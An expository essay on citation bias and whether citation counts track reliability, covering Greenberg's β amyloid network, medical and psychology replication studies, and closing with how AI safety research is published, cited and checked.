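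Greenberg also found these distortions in funded grant proposals. He requested 27 from the US National Institutes of Health, which released nine. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or what he calls invention, a category that includes transmutation and dead-end citations. Of their 23 citations to primary data, 20 were to supportive papers, two misrepresented Leclerc's results and one was to critical evidence. One applicant justified a focus on β amyloid by stating that precursor material accumulates early, but one of the two papers cited had only proposed this and the other had called it likely. Greenberg had no rejected proposals for comparison, so he could not test whether distorted citations helped applicants win funding.

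### Removing the bias in a simulation

Greenberg used a simulation to test whether neglect of critical papers could explain which papers became authorities. He altered the network so that every paper that made a supportive statement also acknowledged equivalent critical evidence available at the time, then recalculated the scores. Five of the six critical papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones.

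The result follows fairly directly from Kleinberg's method. A paper's authority is the sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it, so a reference from each of the big reviews raises it a great deal. Still, the simulation shows that the critical papers were early and numerous enough to rank as authorities if citation had been even-handed. Greenberg also argues that belief in the claim would then have been balanced. This is less certain, because readers who knew both groups of papers could have compared the experiments and decided that one group was much better.

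### Three ways of counting the same papers

The ten primary papers give very different verdicts depending on how a reviewer weights them. The verdict S again runs from −1 to +1.

| Weighting | Calculation | Verdict S |
|---|---|---|
| By citations | 0.94 − 0.06 | +0.88 |
| One vote per paper | (4 − 6) / 10 | −0.20 |
| One vote per laboratory | (0.33 − 4) / 5 | −0.73 |

Counted by laboratory, the ten papers come from five groups. Askanas and Engel's laboratory wrote four supportive papers and two critical ones, so its average is (4 − 2)/6, or +0.33. The other four critical papers came from four different groups, which each count as −1. If the first laboratory counted as a full supporter despite its two critical papers, the verdict would be −0.60.

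Weighting by citations also leaves little independent evidence. By Kish's formula, the ten papers count as at most 4.5 equally weighted papers, and they reach 4.5 only if citations are spread evenly within each group. The true figure is probably lower, because 94% of the weight falls on papers from one laboratory, and those papers could share the same mistakes.

None of the three verdicts establishes whether the claim is true. If it is false, one vote per paper gives an average error of 0.80, and weighting by citations raises this to 1.88. If it is true, the errors are −1.20 and −0.12, so weighting by citations removes nine-tenths of the error. The citation network contains no information about whether the claim is true, so it can't show whether weighting amplifies the error or reduces it.

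Counting votes also ignores the quality of the experiments. A team that missed β amyloid because it used an insensitive method should not cancel out a team that found it with a good one. The count combines two questions, whether the molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle and whether they are specific to this disease. The two critical papers from Askanas and Engel's laboratory are mainly about specificity, and without them the vote is tied at four to four.

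The choice of papers also matters. Greenberg's ten do not include a 1993 paper by Villanova and colleagues, whose title reports the precursor protein in this disease and one other. That finding would support the claim that the protein is present in this disease, but count against the claim that it is specific to it.

### Greenberg's side in the dispute

Greenberg chose a single claim, so his study cannot show how common such networks are. He also did most of the coding himself. A second researcher, Anthony Amato, checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

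Greenberg was also a party to the scientific dispute. In *Inclusion Body Myositis* (Greenberg, 2009), a review for specialists, he attacked the β amyloid theory, called the reasoning behind its animal models flawed and accused other investigators of citation bias. He recommended research on the breakdown of cell nuclei in muscle, which his own group had reported. He later worked on ulviprubart, a treatment based on a rival explanation, and co-authored *Ulviprubart Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics (PK/PD), and Safety* (Needham, Henderson and colleagues, 2025). The drug is an antibody that removes some of the immune cells, called T cells, that invade patients' muscles.

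Greenberg's stake in the dispute is not evidence that he miscounted. The imbalance of 94% to 6% is too large for a few debatable classifications to explain, and he published the exact text of the statements so that others could check his coding. His stake matters more for close judgements, such as whether Leclerc's few positive fibres confirmed the claim. Those judgements would have been more convincing if coders with no view on the disease had made them.

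Later research has weakened the β amyloid theory, though part of the claim remains open. The Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base's *Inclusion Body Myositis*, an online record of evidence about the disease, labels the theory "deprecated". Its curators reject the claim that β amyloid is specific to the disease, because similar deposits occur in muscles that lost their nerve supply to polio long ago and in some childhood muscle diseases. In one set of biopsies, 23% of fibres had misplaced deposits of another protein, TDP-43, while one antibody test for β amyloid detected it in 0.00%.

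The curators of the Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base treat the abnormal presence of β amyloid as unresolved. The laboratory that proposed the theory later reported small clusters of the protein in every patient sample and in none of its controls. A literature search in 2026 found no independent replication of this result. A group in Tübingen provided some indirect support in *Increased [11C]PIB-PET levels in inclusion body myositis* (2010), where it interpreted body scans as a sign of the protein in patients' muscles. According to the curators, nobody has yet done the decisive experiment, in which several laboratories would measure β amyloid in blinded samples by mass spectrometry, which does not depend on antibodies.

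The curators also list Greenberg's citation network among their reasons for doubting the theory. The network contains no measurements of muscle, so it should have almost no weight as evidence about the disease, but it is a good reason to go back to the primary papers.

The failures of the β amyloid theory do not prove its rivals right. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, favour the view that inflammation comes first and overloads the fibres' protein-clearing systems, so that β amyloid and other deposits build up later. *Emerging therapies in idiopathic inflammatory myopathies* (2025) describes the primary cause as still under debate, although recent evidence suggests that inflammation comes before degeneration. In February 2026, Abcuro announced that its drug ulviprubart had missed the main goals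 of a large trial.

### Diets, stroke drugs and bisphenol A

Researchers have traced the citations behind other medical claims, with much more varied results. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined how review articles presented the trial evidence on whether eating less fat, or replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, helps people who already have heart disease. Researchers published four randomised trials of these diets between 1965 and 1968. The researcher who ran the Oslo trial concluded that such a diet helped, while those who ran the other three concluded that it did not. No comparable trial's full results appeared before 1984, when a US government panel endorsed these diets, so reviewers had the same four trials to discuss for some 16 years.

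Leng found 62 reviews from that period that discussed the trials' results. All 28 reviews that favoured the diet cited the Oslo trial, and 23 of them cited no other trial. The bias was much weaker in the other reviews. Just one of the 17 neutral reviews cited only the Oslo trial. Of the 17 reviews that opposed the diet, five cited only the trials against it, and three cited only the Oslo trial but disagreed with its author's interpretation.

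Across all the reviews, the Oslo trial received 57 citations and the other three trials together received 64. Weighting the trials by citations gives a verdict of −0.06, compared with −0.50 when each trial counts equally. Counting only the citations in favourable reviews gives +0.51. A nearly even total can therefore hide a group of reviewers who cite mostly one side. Leng could not tell whether these reviewers ignored the other trials because they already believed in the diet, or believed in it because they had not come across those trials.

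By 2017, the 17 reviews opposing the diet had themselves received 1,017 citations, while the 28 favourable ones had received only 651. Weighting the reviews by citations would have turned a slight majority in favour of the diet (+0.18) into a slight majority against it (−0.17). These counts include decades of citations made after 1984, so they do not show which reviews doctors relied on at the time. Leng also declined to judge the diet from any of this, because researchers have studied it much more since.

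The imbalance was larger for alteplase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause many strokes. Misemer, Platts-Mills and Jones (2016), in *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke*, compared eight trials. The two positive trials averaged 333 citations a year, the four neutral ones 96, and the two negative ones 35. Trial size did not explain the difference. A neutral trial with 3,035 patients received 104 citations a year, while a positive one with 624 patients received 330. Trials of other clot-dissolving drugs followed the same order, averaging 112, 41 and 22.

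If neutral trials count as zero, one vote per trial gives a verdict of 0, weighting by citations gives +0.53, and weighting by patients gives +0.10. Even the last figure is crude, because a neutral trial may have measured a real benefit too imprecisely to confirm it, and a meta-analysis would combine the measured effects instead of the verdicts. Misemer and colleagues did not read the citing sentences, so some citations may be criticisms. Treatment guidelines recommend alteplase for selected patients, and authors might cite the positive trials because those trials showed when the drug works.

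The evidence on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastic food containers, shows a much smaller bias. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, identified 169 papers, with 12,432 opportunities for one to cite another and 808 actual citations. They posted their study plan online before collecting the data. Papers with statistically significant results were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers without such results, and this remained true after the researchers adjusted for study design. Papers with mixed results were at least as likely to be cited as those with significant results.

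Whether a paper was cited depended more on who wrote it than on what it found. Authors were about five times as likely to cite their own work as other people's, and papers by the best-established authors were about three times as likely to be cited as papers by the least established. Urlings and colleagues found no sign that authors preferred papers whose results matched their own, and describe the bias as possibly limited in size. But 60 of the 169 papers had no citations within the network, so a reader who followed references would have missed them whatever their results.

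The table applies the same scoring to the primary evidence in all four studies, counting neutral and mixed results as zero. The bisphenol A figures are approximate because they come from rounded citation rates.

| Claim | Papers for / neutral or mixed / against | Citations per paper, for relative to against | One vote per paper | Weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β amyloid is abnormal in muscle in this disease | 4 / 0 / 6 | 23 | −0.20 | +0.88 |
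| Fat-controlled diets help heart patients | 1 / 0 / 3 | 2.7 | −0.50 | −0.06 |
| Alteplase helps stroke patients | 2 / 4 / 2 | 9.5 | 0 | +0.53 |
| Bisphenol A harms human health | 40 / 47 / 36 | about 1.5 | +0.03 | about +0.1 |

Weighting by citations moved every verdict towards the claim, but it changed a rejection into clear support only for β amyloid. If supportive papers average r times as many citations as opposing ones, the weighted verdict is positive whenever supportive papers make up more than 1/(1 + r) of the two groups. When r is 1.5, as for bisphenol A, that threshold is 40%, so the bias can reverse the verdict only if between 40% and 50% of the papers are supportive. When r is 23, as for β amyloid, the threshold is about 4%, so the weighted verdict would be positive for almost any claim with a few supportive papers.

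Researchers picked these four claims because the evidence conflicted, the public was arguing about them or the answer mattered to patients, so they are not a random sample. Urlings and colleagues' figure of 1.5 is close to the average in a pooled analysis of many fields, so the β amyloid network is better evidence of how much citation can distort a claim than of how much it usually does.

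## Whether citation counts track reliability

Larger samples give a better idea of how often citations mislead. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, collected 52 studies of citation bias from many fields and pooled their results. Papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). The evidence of bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. Urlings and colleagues report that 29 of the 52 studies found bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none.

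### Positive results and positive conclusions

Citation counts depended more on what authors concluded than on whether their results were significant. Papers whose authors said they had found support for their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many citations as other papers (2.0 to 3.7). Perhaps many people who cite a paper rely on its abstract, where the conclusion is easy to find. If so, reading too much into mixed data will gain an author citations.

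But the figures of 1.6 and 2.7 may come from different sets of studies, so the choice of topics could explain some of the gap. In Urlings and colleagues' bisphenol A network, the ratio was 1.65 for conclusions, only slightly above the ratio of 1.5 for significance.

As with β amyloid, the effect of citation bias on an error depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose three in ten tests of a false claim wrongly support it, so that a plain count has an average error of 0.60. If supportive papers have 1.6 times as many citations as the others, weighting by citations raises the error to 0.81. At 2.7 times, the error is 1.07, and the weighted result narrowly favours the false claim. Now suppose the claim is true and three in ten tests wrongly oppose it. Weighting by citations then shrinks the error from −0.60 to −0.42 at 1.6 times and to −0.27 at 2.7 times. Citation bias therefore does most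 harm in a field where many of the ideas tested are false.

Part of the bias comes from journals. Gøtzsche, in *Citation bias*, describes Jannot and colleagues' study of medical papers, in which significant results attracted twice as many citations as other results. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for each journal's impact factor, a measure of how many citations its recent papers receive. But significant results may be what get papers into prominent journals, in which case the adjustment hides a real effect. The unadjusted figure is the relevant one for a citation-weighted synthesis, which weights papers by the citations they actually have, whatever the reason for them.

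Gøtzsche also describes a case in which the popular side was probably wrong. His group's systematic review of ways to reduce house dust mites found no benefit for people with asthma, and its latest version covers 55 randomised trials with 3,121 patients. The group then examined 38 narrative reviews that recommended physical methods of control. The selection of trials cited was more favourable than the evidence available to the reviewers in 27 of them, and less favourable in only one. The most cited trial had seven patients per group, and Gøtzsche says its reported benefit was a mistake. Like Greenberg, he was a party to the medical dispute in which he counted citations.

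Citation bias sometimes favors unsupportive results. Reviews of pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite an unsupportive trial as a supportive one. Six of the seven trials from 1980 or later were unsupportive, so the reviewers may simply have preferred recent work.

Citations can also fail to reflect how much data a study has. The largest trial of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery, had 1,784 patients, 28 times as many as the median trial. Only 7 of 44 later trial reports cited it. Gøtzsche reports that Duyx and colleagues found no relation between research quality and citations in the studies they reviewed.

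Citation bias can affect even systematic reviews, which aim to find every relevant study. Vassar, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews*, examined 539 reviews of ear, nose and throat medicine. In 72% of them, the reviewers had looked for more studies in the reference lists of those they had already found, and most of these reviewers did no other supplementary search. None of them listed the studies they had found this way, so we can't tell how much the practice changed their conclusions. But reviewers who abandoned it could miss relevant studies. In an earlier review of complex health interventions, which Vassar and colleagues discuss, reference lists supplied 41% of the included articles and database searches only 35%.

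### How often a source supports the sentence that cites it

Anyone who judges a paper's reliability by its citation count also assumes that authors describe their sources correctly. Medical researchers have tested this since the 1980s by comparing citing sentences with the papers they cite. They call a citing sentence a "quotation" even if it uses none of the source's words.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of quotation accuracy, covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% are seriously wrong. A serious error usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. In one early example, authors made a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome.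 A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The error rate has not improved in four decades, although it appears to have. The same researchers' earlier estimate, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), was 25.4%. Many of the underlying studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, which made the rate too high because a paper can cite one reference in several sentences. Mogull (2017) corrected the calculation in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* and got 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 studies in their 2015 review, they got 17.0%, almost the same as their new estimate.

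The true average could be somewhat higher, because the 22 studies for which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. Results also vary so much that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Journals with higher impact factors had only slightly lower error rates, so a journal's prestige is little help to a reader.

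Misquotations that fall evenly on good and bad papers make citation counts noisier without making them covary with error, so they need not lead a synthesis to favour the wrong papers. They do more damage when they all distort the evidence in the same direction, as in the β amyloid network, where three papers cited contrary evidence as confirmation. Baethge and Jergas's misquotation rates do not separate errors that strengthen a claim from errors that weaken it.

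Errors can also build up if authors copy a claim from one another without checking the original source. If each retelling has an 8% chance of introducing a serious error and nobody corrects them, the chance that a claim is seriously wrong after five retellings is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. People writing a synthesis can avoid this by going back to the primary evidence.

### Papers that failed to replicate

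Large replication projects, in which new teams repeat published experiments, give a rough test of which papers are reliable. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used three such projects to get a sample of 80 papers, with 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. They counted a paper as replicated if the new experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and half of the papers met this standard. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed averaged 153 more Google Scholar citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

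Experts bet on the replications before seeing the results, and the papers they expected to fail also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

If they are right, the link between citations and unreliability may exist only in leading journals. Suppose half of interesting papers and half of dull papers are sound, and a journal rejects only papers that are both dull and unsound. Then every dull paper it publishes is sound, but only half of its interesting papers are. If interesting papers attract more citations, the journal's more cited papers will tend to be less reliable, even though citations and reliability are unrelated among all the papers submitted.

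Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. He could not work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy arrived at 80 papers, so he used all 139 in the three projects. Their paper explains that they kept only the 41 of 100 psychology papers on which experts had placed bets. Raff's sample therefore contains many more psychology papers, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy agree that the gap within psychology is small and not statistically significant.

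Raff's main statistical objection is that the Poisson model assumes citation counts have a variance equal to their mean, while in his data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which do not depend on that assumption, and this weakens the objection. The high variance is still a reason for caution, because a few famous papers can determine the size of an average gap in a sample of 80.

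Raff also ran six simpler regressions on the pooled papers, and none showed more citations for papers that failed to replicate. Papers that replicated had significantly more citations in Semantic Scholar's counts but not in Google Scholar's. Raff attributes this inconsistency to pooling fields with different citation rates.

Pooling the three projects could make citations and replication look related even if they were unrelated within each project. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a *Nature* or *Science* paper receives 40 citations a year, an economics paper 8 and a psychology paper 5, whether or not it replicates. In the three projects, 62% of the *Nature* and *Science* papers replicated, 61% of the economics papers and 39% of the psychology papers. Across all 139 papers, those that replicated would then average about 13 citations a year and those that failed about 9. Serra-Garcia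 and Gneezy adjusted for the project each paper came from, so this problem should affect their result less.

Raff's preferred model estimates a separate effect for each field and follows citations year by year. Using this model, Raff found no relation between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. After adding a set of medical replications to the model, Raff found that medical papers that replicated had more citations than those that didn't.

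### Larger samples and wider margins of error

Other studies of psychology also find little or no relation. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi found that papers that fail to replicate spread through the literature as quickly as papers that replicate, according to the abstract in MURI's *Professor Brian Uzzi Publishes in PNAS* (2020), an announcement from a university research programme. In Arslan's *Revised* (2019), an online analysis of 99 papers from the psychology project, papers that replicated had 0.4% more citations than the rest, but the standard error implies a range from about 32% fewer to 49% more. A gap of 153 citations with a mean of 438 means, very roughly, that failed papers averaged 1.4 times as many citations as successful ones, so the successful papers had about 30% fewer. That figure is within Arslan's range, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

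Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, combined 190 replication attempts in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. Their analysis favoured, by 13 to 1, the hypothesis that citations do not predict replication.

Dougherty and Horne also used software to check 667,208 statistical tests in 45,144 articles. About 12.6% of the articles contained at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant, and most of these errors made a result look significant when it was not. Articles with such an error averaged 52.1 citations, compared with 46.8 for the others. This difference disappeared after they adjusted for the area of psychology, the year and other factors. Even without the adjustment, weighting a synthesis by citations would raise the share of weight on articles with these errors only from 12.6% to about 13.9%.

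The largest study of replicability, *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023), used a weaker measure than actual replications. It used a machine learning model to estimate how likely more than 14,000 papers were to replicate, and found no relation between these estimates and citations. Papers that attracted more media attention were more likely to fail. However, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the model's training data and found that its scores varied with features such as writing style, which do not make a finding replicable. The lack of a relation between citations and the model's scores is therefore only modest evidence about whether highly cited papers replicate more often.

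These results seem hard to reconcile with a citation ratio of 1.6 or 2.7 in favour of positive findings. This may be because replication projects mostly leave out null results. In the psychology project, 97% of the original experiments had reported significant findings. Replication studies therefore compare positive papers about different claims, whereas citation bias appears mainly when positive and negative papers address the same claim. Positive results could be cited much more than negative ones even if citation counts were almost useless for identifying which positive results are sound.

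Meta-analyses avoid part of this problem because they compare studies of the same question. In *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis drew a large random sample of meta-analyses from all disciplines and found that small, early and highly cited studies tended to overestimate effects. This is close to a direct measurement of the covariance between citations and error, and the covariance is in the direction that makes weighting by citations harmful. Fanelli and colleagues describe the biases as relatively small overall, but with large differences between fields. They compared each study with the combined result of the others, which could itself be too high if journals had rejected negative studies.

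Rarely cited papers are mostly missing from the evidence on replication. Lewandowsky and Oberauer, in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, calculate that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years and only 1.3% receive more than 50. Projects that replicate papers from leading journals cover little of that range. Even highly cited papers often go unreplicated. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a suitable replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited medical studies.

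### What happens after a replication fails

Even if citation counts do not track reliability at first, they could begin to as researchers learn which results failed. The evidence suggests that any such change is small.

The largest estimate comes from *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), which followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate. The study used each paper's earlier citations, and the usual rise and fall of citations with age, to predict how many it would have received without the failure. On average, a failed replication was associated with a 14% drop, from 24.1 citations a year to 20.8, and the drop grew over time.

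Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated successfully, so their method would count a general loss of trust in older psychology as an effect of failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's figures make this a serious possibility. After the replication projects appeared, papers that had failed to replicate received about 9 fewer citations a year than their earlier growth would suggest, and papers that had replicated received about 8 fewer.

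Studies with a comparison group find smaller effects. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles that one project had tried to replicate. He estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little sign that citations changed after 95 replications from the same project. A project that reports a hundred results at once may draw little attention to any one of them, so replications published individually might have more effect.

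Strong contradictions do not seem to change citations much either. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) studied four prominent cases in which many laboratories had jointly repeated an experiment and clearly contradicted the original result. Favourable citations fell slightly afterwards and unfavourable ones rose slightly. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science*, most researchers who kept citing the original papers ignored the failed replications.

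Authors rarely mention contrary evidence even when it is easy to find. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a broader test, counting any mention of a failed replication or mixed evidence, and found such mentions in 12% of later citations to papers that had failed to replicate. In Greenberg's β amyloid network, about 3% of citations were critical.

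If critical citations are this rare, a synthesis that counts them as support will not inflate a paper's weight by much. Their rarity does more harm to readers who follow citations, since they will seldom come across the correction. Total citation counts also never go down. At the rates Clark and colleagues estimate, a paper that fails to replicate gains another 208 citations over the next ten years, only 33 fewer than it otherwise would have. A synthesis that weights papers by total citations would therefore give it more weight after the failed replication than before.

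Retraction seems to reduce citations more than a failed replication does. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite a 2013 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that papers receive significantly fewer citations after a retraction. This is plausible because journals attach retraction notices to the paper itself, whereas a failed replication is usually published elsewhere and leaves the original unmarked. Most unreliable papers are never retracted, so retractions correct only a small part of the problem.

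### How far the results apply to machine learning

Reproducible machine learning papers seem to be cited more. Raff tried to reproduce the results of many machine learning papers himself and failed with nearly 100. The papers he could reproduce had more citations, as did papers that shared their code and papers with more references per page. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) notes that later research also links sharing code to higher citations, but that very few studies have examined the field's incentives for rigour.

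Research on computer models of biological systems has had a similar result. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 received about 30% more citations than the others. The relation was much less certain when the analysis included papers from as early as 2010.

The table puts the available figures on one scale. A ratio above 1 means that citations favour the less reliable papers.

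| Study | What counted as unreliable | Citations of unreliable papers relative to reliable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 80 papers from leading journals | Failed replication | about 1.4 |
| Arslan, 99 psychology papers | Failed replication | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.5) |
| Dougherty and Horne, 45,144 articles | Error about statistical significance | 1.1 |
| *Bayesian estimation*, systems biology models | Model not reproducible | about 0.8 |

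A low ratio in computational fields may have more to do with usefulness than with truth. Researchers build on methods they can get to work, and cite them when they do. A paper that omits a crucial setting is hard to reproduce and use, but its claim may still be correct. Other papers are easy to use but wrong, since shared code reproduces its authors' mistakes along with their results, as Raff himself points out. He also chose the papers according to his own interests, so they may not represent the field.

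Psychological replications usually test a claim on new people, which is closer to asking whether it is true. Checking some machine learning claims is more like this than like rebuilding an algorithm. For example, a researcher might observe a behaviour in one language model under one set of instructions and conclude that language models in general behave that way. Running the same code again would confirm the observation without testing the conclusion. The results from psychology are probably the better guide to such claims, although no study has yet compared citations with their accuracy in machine learning.

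On present evidence, positive results receive about 1.6 to 2.7 times as many citations as negative ones, mostly in biomedicine. Among positive results, citation counts are close to useless for telling which are sound, and in leading journals unsound results may receive up to about 1.4 times as many citations as sound ones. In machine learning, a high citation count is modest evidence that other people can get a paper's method to work, but much weaker evidence that its conclusions are right.

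## How AI safety research is published, cited and checked

AI safety research appears in more places than medical or psychological research, and many of them have no peer review. Besides preprints and LessWrong posts, researchers present papers at machine learning conferences and write for the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. AI companies publish research on their own websites, along with system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The same finding may appear in several of these places, for example as a forum post and then, a year later, as a conference paper.

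### What citation databases can see

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the part of the field that academic databases cover. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, which mainly index peer-reviewed work, for AI papers that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment. They found more papers by following references from 11 influential works, then screened the 2,783 candidates down to 383.

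These papers cover a much broader range of topics than the public debate about human extinction suggests. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noisy data and outliers. Others covered inputs designed to fool a model, or software agents that must explore without causing damage. The smallest group included work on corrigibility, which is whether a system lets people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering in areas such as aviation and medicine, and argue that people can contribute without being concerned about existential risk.

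The choice of databases may partly explain these results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that their search missed many preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Corrigibility may look like a minor topic because few people study it, or because those who do publish elsewhere. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also weighted papers by citation count when choosing which ones would represent each type of risk.

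Google Scholar and OpenAlex have wider coverage because they include preprints. The technical report on the Qwen2.5 language models, for example, is a preprint with more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar. Forum posts are harder to count. A database may record that a paper cites a post, but it generally doesn't treat the post as a publication with references, so a search may never find the post.

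Even a formal citation to a post can name the wrong author. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites a post about how AI systems can end up with the wrong goals and lists its author as "Alignment Forum". A database that matches citations by author would not count this one for the person who wrote the post.

### Who writes with whom

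Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias, privacy and accountability. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their co-author network covers the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

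Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but this figure probably leaves out collaborations with authors they classed as "mixed", meaning those who had used terms from both fields. Just over half of the authors in the network were mixed. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% with other ethics authors. The overall rate is higher than both, but it fits them exactly if every collaboration with a mixed author is dropped. If so, separation among the remaining authors is strong, since random pairing would keep only about half of their collaborations within a field. But the figure then doesn't cover the larger group who work across both fields.

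Other measurements show a smaller gap between safety and ethics researchers. Chains of at most five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

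Roytburg and Miller also examined the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of these chains. The figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, because a few people have so many co-authors that they would connect almost any two halves of the network. The 58.0% is therefore weak evidence that the link between these two fields is especially fragile.

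The effect of this separation on errors is unclear. Ethics researchers who never work with safety researchers may judge safety claims more independently, but they may also be less likely to read them. Roytburg and Miller analyzed co-authorship instead of citations because they considered citation data too noisy, so their study can't show which papers each side reads or cites. It also leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, and doesn't measure how many independent groups work on any particular safety claim.

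The field's growth also makes a citation-weighted synthesis lean towards older work. Roytburg and Miller count 510 safety and ethics papers at these conferences in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. When output grows this fast, a large share of the evidence is always too new to have many citations.

### A community built on trust

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied a narrower group. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. An epistemic community shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The researchers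 examined how this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports that Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike, and noted that a fairly small group had a large influence on policy. A claim could spread there because people trust whoever made it. Their ethnography can show how this might happen, but not how often it leads people to believe something false.

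Whether AI safety is a small field depends on who counts as a member. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 9,634 authors had used only safety terms, but only 1,233 of them had published two or more papers at these conferences. The terms included "testing" and "robustness", which many people with no connection to LessWrong also use. The community that Ahmed and colleagues describe is probably much smaller, and the risk of shared mistakes is greatest for claims that only its members study.

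### How often anyone checks a result

Navaie mainly argues for a code of research conduct, but the paper also contains two small sets of measurements. For the first, Navaie read ten papers and recorded whether each met five simple standards. Four of the papers were about training models from human feedback, three about safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), two about the internal workings of models, and one about robustness.

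| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Substantive discussion of uncertainty or limitations | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

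None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. This suggests that researchers rarely arrange an outside check before publication. Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common in alignment research, but a paper cannot cite checks published after it, so the result leaves open how often others check the work later. Navaie argues for a code that would require independent verification, but did all the coding for this study alone.

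For the second set, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met) on each of the code's eight principles. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie on 83% of the scores. All eight papers scored 0 for comprehensive reporting, which includes disclosing failed experiments and conflicts of interest, and 0 for a structured account of uncertainty.

Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group, but the averages in the paper contradict this. The two red-teaming papers scored 0, the four papers on human feedback averaged 0.75, and the other two, on interpretability and robustness, each scored 1. The average for all eight was about 0.6. The principle also asks authors to supply everything needed for a replication, which may explain the partial credit.

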